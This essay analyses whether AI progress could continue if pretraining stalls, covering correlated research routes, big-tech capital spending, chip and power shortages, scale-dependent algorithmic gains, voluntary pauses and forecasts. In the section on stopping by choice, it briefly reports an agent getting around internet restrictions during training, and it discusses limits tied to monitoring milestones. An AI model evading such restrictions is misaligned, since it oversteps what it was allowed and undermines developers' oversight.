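Suppose pretraining stops improving models, and four other routes each have a 30% chance of keeping progress going. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so the chance that at least one works is 76%.

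Now suppose there is also a 30% chance of something that stops all four, such as a collapse in investment. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but it can work only in the 70% of cases where nothing stops them all. It must therefore work in 0.30 / 0.70 = 43% of those cases. At least one of the four works in 89.3% of them, so the overall chance is 0.70 × 0.893, or 63%. The general formula is

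P = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p/(1 − s))ⁿ]

P is the chance that at least one route works, n is the number of routes, p is the overall chance that any given route works, and s is the chance of a shared limit that blocks them all. The table keeps p at 30%.

| Number of routes | No shared limit | 30% chance of a shared limit | 60% chance of a shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 38% |
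| 4 | 76% | 63% | 40% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% | 40% |

P can never exceed 1 − s. With a 60% chance of a shared limit, going from four routes to ten adds almost nothing.

Routes can also depend on each other even if no single limit blocks them all. If two of the four always succeed or fail together, they count as one route, and the 76% chance that at least one route succeeds falls to 66%. If the four form two such pairs, it falls to 51%.

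### Who pays for the compute

All the routes use compute. Reasoning models use it for every answer, reinforcement learning for every attempt, looped models each time they rerun a layer, and diffusion models for extra training.

The four largest data centre operators spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. Most of the money went on chips and data centres. The table also shows the companies' free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capital spending) and their plans for the whole year, which are listed in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

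| Company | Capital spending, third quarter ($ billion) | Free cash flow, third quarter ($ billion) | Planned capital spending, 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | over 50 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were together about $45 billion short for the quarter in 2026, compared with a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion.

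Investors may not keep providing such sums. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after they announced these results, although the spending is bringing in revenue. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. But the research firm Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be at risk of write-downs by 2030 if AI revenue disappoints, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026).

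The recent growth in spending can't last for many years. If spending kept rising by a factor of 1.8 a year, the four companies' total would go from about $730 billion in 2026 to more than $4 trillion in 2029. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their own cash would cover.

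More money also doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (March 2026), Marcus cited two costly disappointments as evidence against scaling. He called Meta's latest model "good but not great", and Elon Musk had admitted that his company xAI was "not built right first time around". However, OpenAI and Anthropic improved their base models rapidly that year, so the problem may have been how Meta and xAI spent the money.

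### Chips, power and building times

Even a company with enough money has to wait for chips. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips for training large models, reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year contracts for memory, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

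TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips for Nvidia and its competitor AMD, said in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply, even after allowing for customers' finances and the power available to data centres. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that the company expects supply to be even tighter in 2027. TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but it would also lose heavily if it built factories that nobody needed. Its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, though it plans to devote most of the new capacity to its most advanced chips. *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) puts the company's capital budget for the year at $60–64 billion.

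Power for new data centres is also scarce. Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* reports that worldwide orders for gas turbines exceed 100 gigawatts, while factories can make only 60–70 gigawatts' worth a year. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect production capacity to reach 87 gigawatts in 2028, still below expected demand of 129. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes shortages of skilled workers and opposition from local residents.

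The table shows how long some of the alternatives take. The figures for the grid and converted jet engines come from UA.News' *US data centers deploy aircraft engines amid power delays*. Those for reactors and Anthropic's generators come from The National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*. The date for the chip factory comes from 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*.

| Source of chips or power | Expected wait |
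|---|---|
| TSMC chip factory announced in October 2026 | Until the first half of 2028 |
| Data centre powered by converted jet engines | About 2 years |
| Gas generators ordered by Anthropic (up to 1.7 gigawatts) | Up to 2 years |
| New large gas turbine in the United States | About 6 years |
| Grid connection for 100 megawatts in Northern Virginia | About 7 years |
| Small modular nuclear reactors | 5–10 years |

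Among the faster options, converted jet engines burn more fuel for the same power and pollute more than ordinary gas turbines, and used turbines may not last long.

Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data centre capacity.

These shortages limit how fast compute can grow, but the chips already in use will keep working. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a company could quickly switch those chips to a promising new method.

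A shortage of chips or power would slow all the routes without blocking them. A hundredfold increase in compute takes a little over three years if compute grows fourfold each year, but more than eleven if it grows 1.5-fold. Progress that relies on such increases could continue, but with much longer gaps between large gains.

### Routes that build on other routes

The routes also depend on each other's success. OpenAI writes that GPT-4 was good at using a chain of thought, and that this motivated the work that led to reasoning models. If pretraining had stalled well before GPT-4, companies might have had no base model that could make good use of long reasoning.

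Reinforcement learning has the same dependence, because it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Longer reasoning in turn relies on reinforcement learning to make the extra tokens useful, so the two are closer to a single route than to separate ones.

Looping and diffusion are linked in a different way, because both usually start with pretraining on text. A limit on what models can learn by predicting text would therefore affect them too. Treating reasoning and reinforcement learning as one pair, and looping and diffusion as another, lowers the result of the illustrative calculation from 76% to 51%. If the only limit is a shortage of text, 51% is probably too low, since diffusion can learn more from repeated text and looping is also useful for adding depth.

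Dependence on past pretraining is also less serious than dependence on future pretraining. OpenAI made large gains from reasoning with o1 and o3, although their pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. If pretraining stalled, base models would keep their current abilities. The stall would limit further gains once reinforcement learning had used up the problems that the existing base model sometimes solves.

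### Algorithmic gains that need scale

A shortage of compute could slow research too. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, and Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that they reduced it by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where this reduction came from. They removed individual improvements from small transformers and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They also compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

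Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and as a group they saved about the same proportion at every size. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer at a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, and 29 times as much at a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, typical of notable models in 2023.

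| Improvement | Estimated saving at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements, with similar savings at every size | 2.6 times |
| **All together** | **about 3,360 times** |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer with little compute would have missed most of the gain, and small experiments would not have shown how large it could become.

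This makes it harder to have a replacement ready when scaling stalls. A company that tests its shelved proposals only on small models could reject one that would work well at full size. Some methods may hurt small models but help large ones. The small experiments in which looping and diffusion do worse than ordinary transformers are therefore inconclusive, although both methods still did worse in the largest matched tests.

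A high historical rate of improvement also doesn't guarantee that researchers are still finding better methods, because the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. These models appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs as developers use more compute, but show no improvement when compared with ordinary transformers, because that advantage stays twofold.

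The estimates are very uncertain. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and a small change in the fitted trend for LSTMs would greatly change the saving at 2023 budgets. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. The experiments left out improvements in training text and all gains from reinforcement learning.

Current designs also benefit from the tools and experience that researchers have built around them. Gundlach and colleagues note that learning to scale transformers well took many years, and that other designs may need similar work. Engineers have written software such as FlashAttention, which lets transformers run faster and use less energy without reducing the amount of arithmetic. Looped transformers and most diffusion models can reuse much of this because they contain the same kinds of layers. Designs that pass vectors from one token to the next would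 need more new work, and during pretraining they leave much of a modern chip idle.

### Stopping by choice

Developers can also stop using a route that still works. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, the company announced a much broader pause. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered all other training of OpenAI's most capable models, evaluations, and any use of the models with tools.

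A broad pause at one company stops its work on every route, however promising. But the pause can be short and leave other developers unaffected. By November, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model with an even lower loss.

Pachocki has proposed a more lasting arrangement. Developers would agree on a limit based on loss and other measures, and none would cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading chains of thought. They would then set the next limit. He gives no number for the first limit, but expects new abilities and poorer monitoring at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best published loss is 0.732, for the unreleased model.

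A limit on loss alone would mainly restrict pretraining and, as Kaplan expects, push developers towards reinforcement learning. Only a wider limit, perhaps one that uses the other measures Pachocki mentions, would restrict all the routes.

It is also unclear whether competing companies would all agree to stop, and any that didn't could continue. Altman said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. Anthropic has called for the industry to pace its progress, but thezvi reports that the company's share prospectus says the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

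Success on one route could also make a deliberate stop more likely. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A developer worried about losing control would then have reason to stop. This would not be a hard plateau, since developers could choose to resume.

### How one route can help another

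The illustrative calculation leaves out the ways routes can support each other. It counts a route as a failure unless it can keep progress going alone, but two weaker routes might be enough together.

Suppose each of four independent routes has a 30% chance of full success and another 30% chance of providing half of what is needed. If one full success or two half successes are enough to avoid a plateau, the chance of avoiding it is 90%, compared with 76% if half successes counted for nothing. A limit shared by the routes would still reduce the 90% chance.

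Gains from different routes can sometimes multiply. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made the models more expensive to run. If better pretraining gave another, independent tenfold gain, the combined gain would be a hundredfold. Longer reasoning can also improve pretraining or later training. A developer can let a model reason at length about a problem, check its answer, and use correct solutions to teach another model to solve such problems with less reasoning.

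However, measured improvements often overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the transformer with the other improvements they tested, the models needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7. Patel and Han also found that combining better text with better recipes produced a smaller gain than the separate results implied. Both experiments tested pretraining changes on small models, so they don't show how much the gains from pretraining and reasoning overlap.

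Some routes can replace a scarce input with a plentiful one. Diffusion can use extra compute to learn more from limited text, though strong weight decay and dropout may do this with less compute. Looping reduces the memory needed for parameters, and the growth in Nvidia's memory contracts suggests that memory is valuable. But figures from Schwethelm and colleagues imply that the saving is small on a chip serving many people at once, because their conversations take up most of the memory.

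Research could relieve a shortage of compute more generally. McCandlish has stated that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which suggests that better algorithms have already replaced some of the compute that earlier trends would have required. AI systems have also begun to help design OpenAI's models. If these systems found better algorithms without many large experiments, research could speed up even while the chip supply grew slowly.

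### Forecasts of slower progress

Forecasts differ partly because researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the two are closely connected, because researchers need experimental compute to find better algorithms. It forecasts the time horizon of AI agents, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that agents complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

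| Increase in time horizon | With a 7-month doubling time | With a 14-month doubling time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 35 months | 70 months | 35 months |
| 1,024 times | 70 months | 140 months | 70 months |

The delay is longer for more ambitious targets because they require more doublings at the slower growth rate. If compute stopped growing, progress in this model would stop too.

The paper's central assumption rules out AI systems rapidly improving their own software without more experimental compute, and the paper acknowledges that this assumption is open to challenge. The paper also estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in training compute, that gives a 14-fold gain each year. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the gain would fall to 3.5-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale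 is almost half the former rate of progress.

Gundlach and colleagues likewise warn that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They criticise forecasts, including *AI 2027*, that assume training efficiency will improve smoothly however much compute is available. Their evidence supports the view that algorithmic progress depends to some extent on compute, but it can't establish how strongly, because it comes from small models and the history of only a few major changes.

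In a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This is consistent with his view that reinforcement learning has already used its cheapest increases in compute and that developers have to pay for longer reasoning on every answer.

Alexander thinks the best forecast is to extend the current trend from scaling language models, even if a new method eventually has to replace them. For the trend to continue through that change, companies would have to find a suitable method quickly and keep getting enough compute to scale it.

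According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The report lists shortages of data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown, and AI systems that speed up AI research as a possible cause of acceleration.
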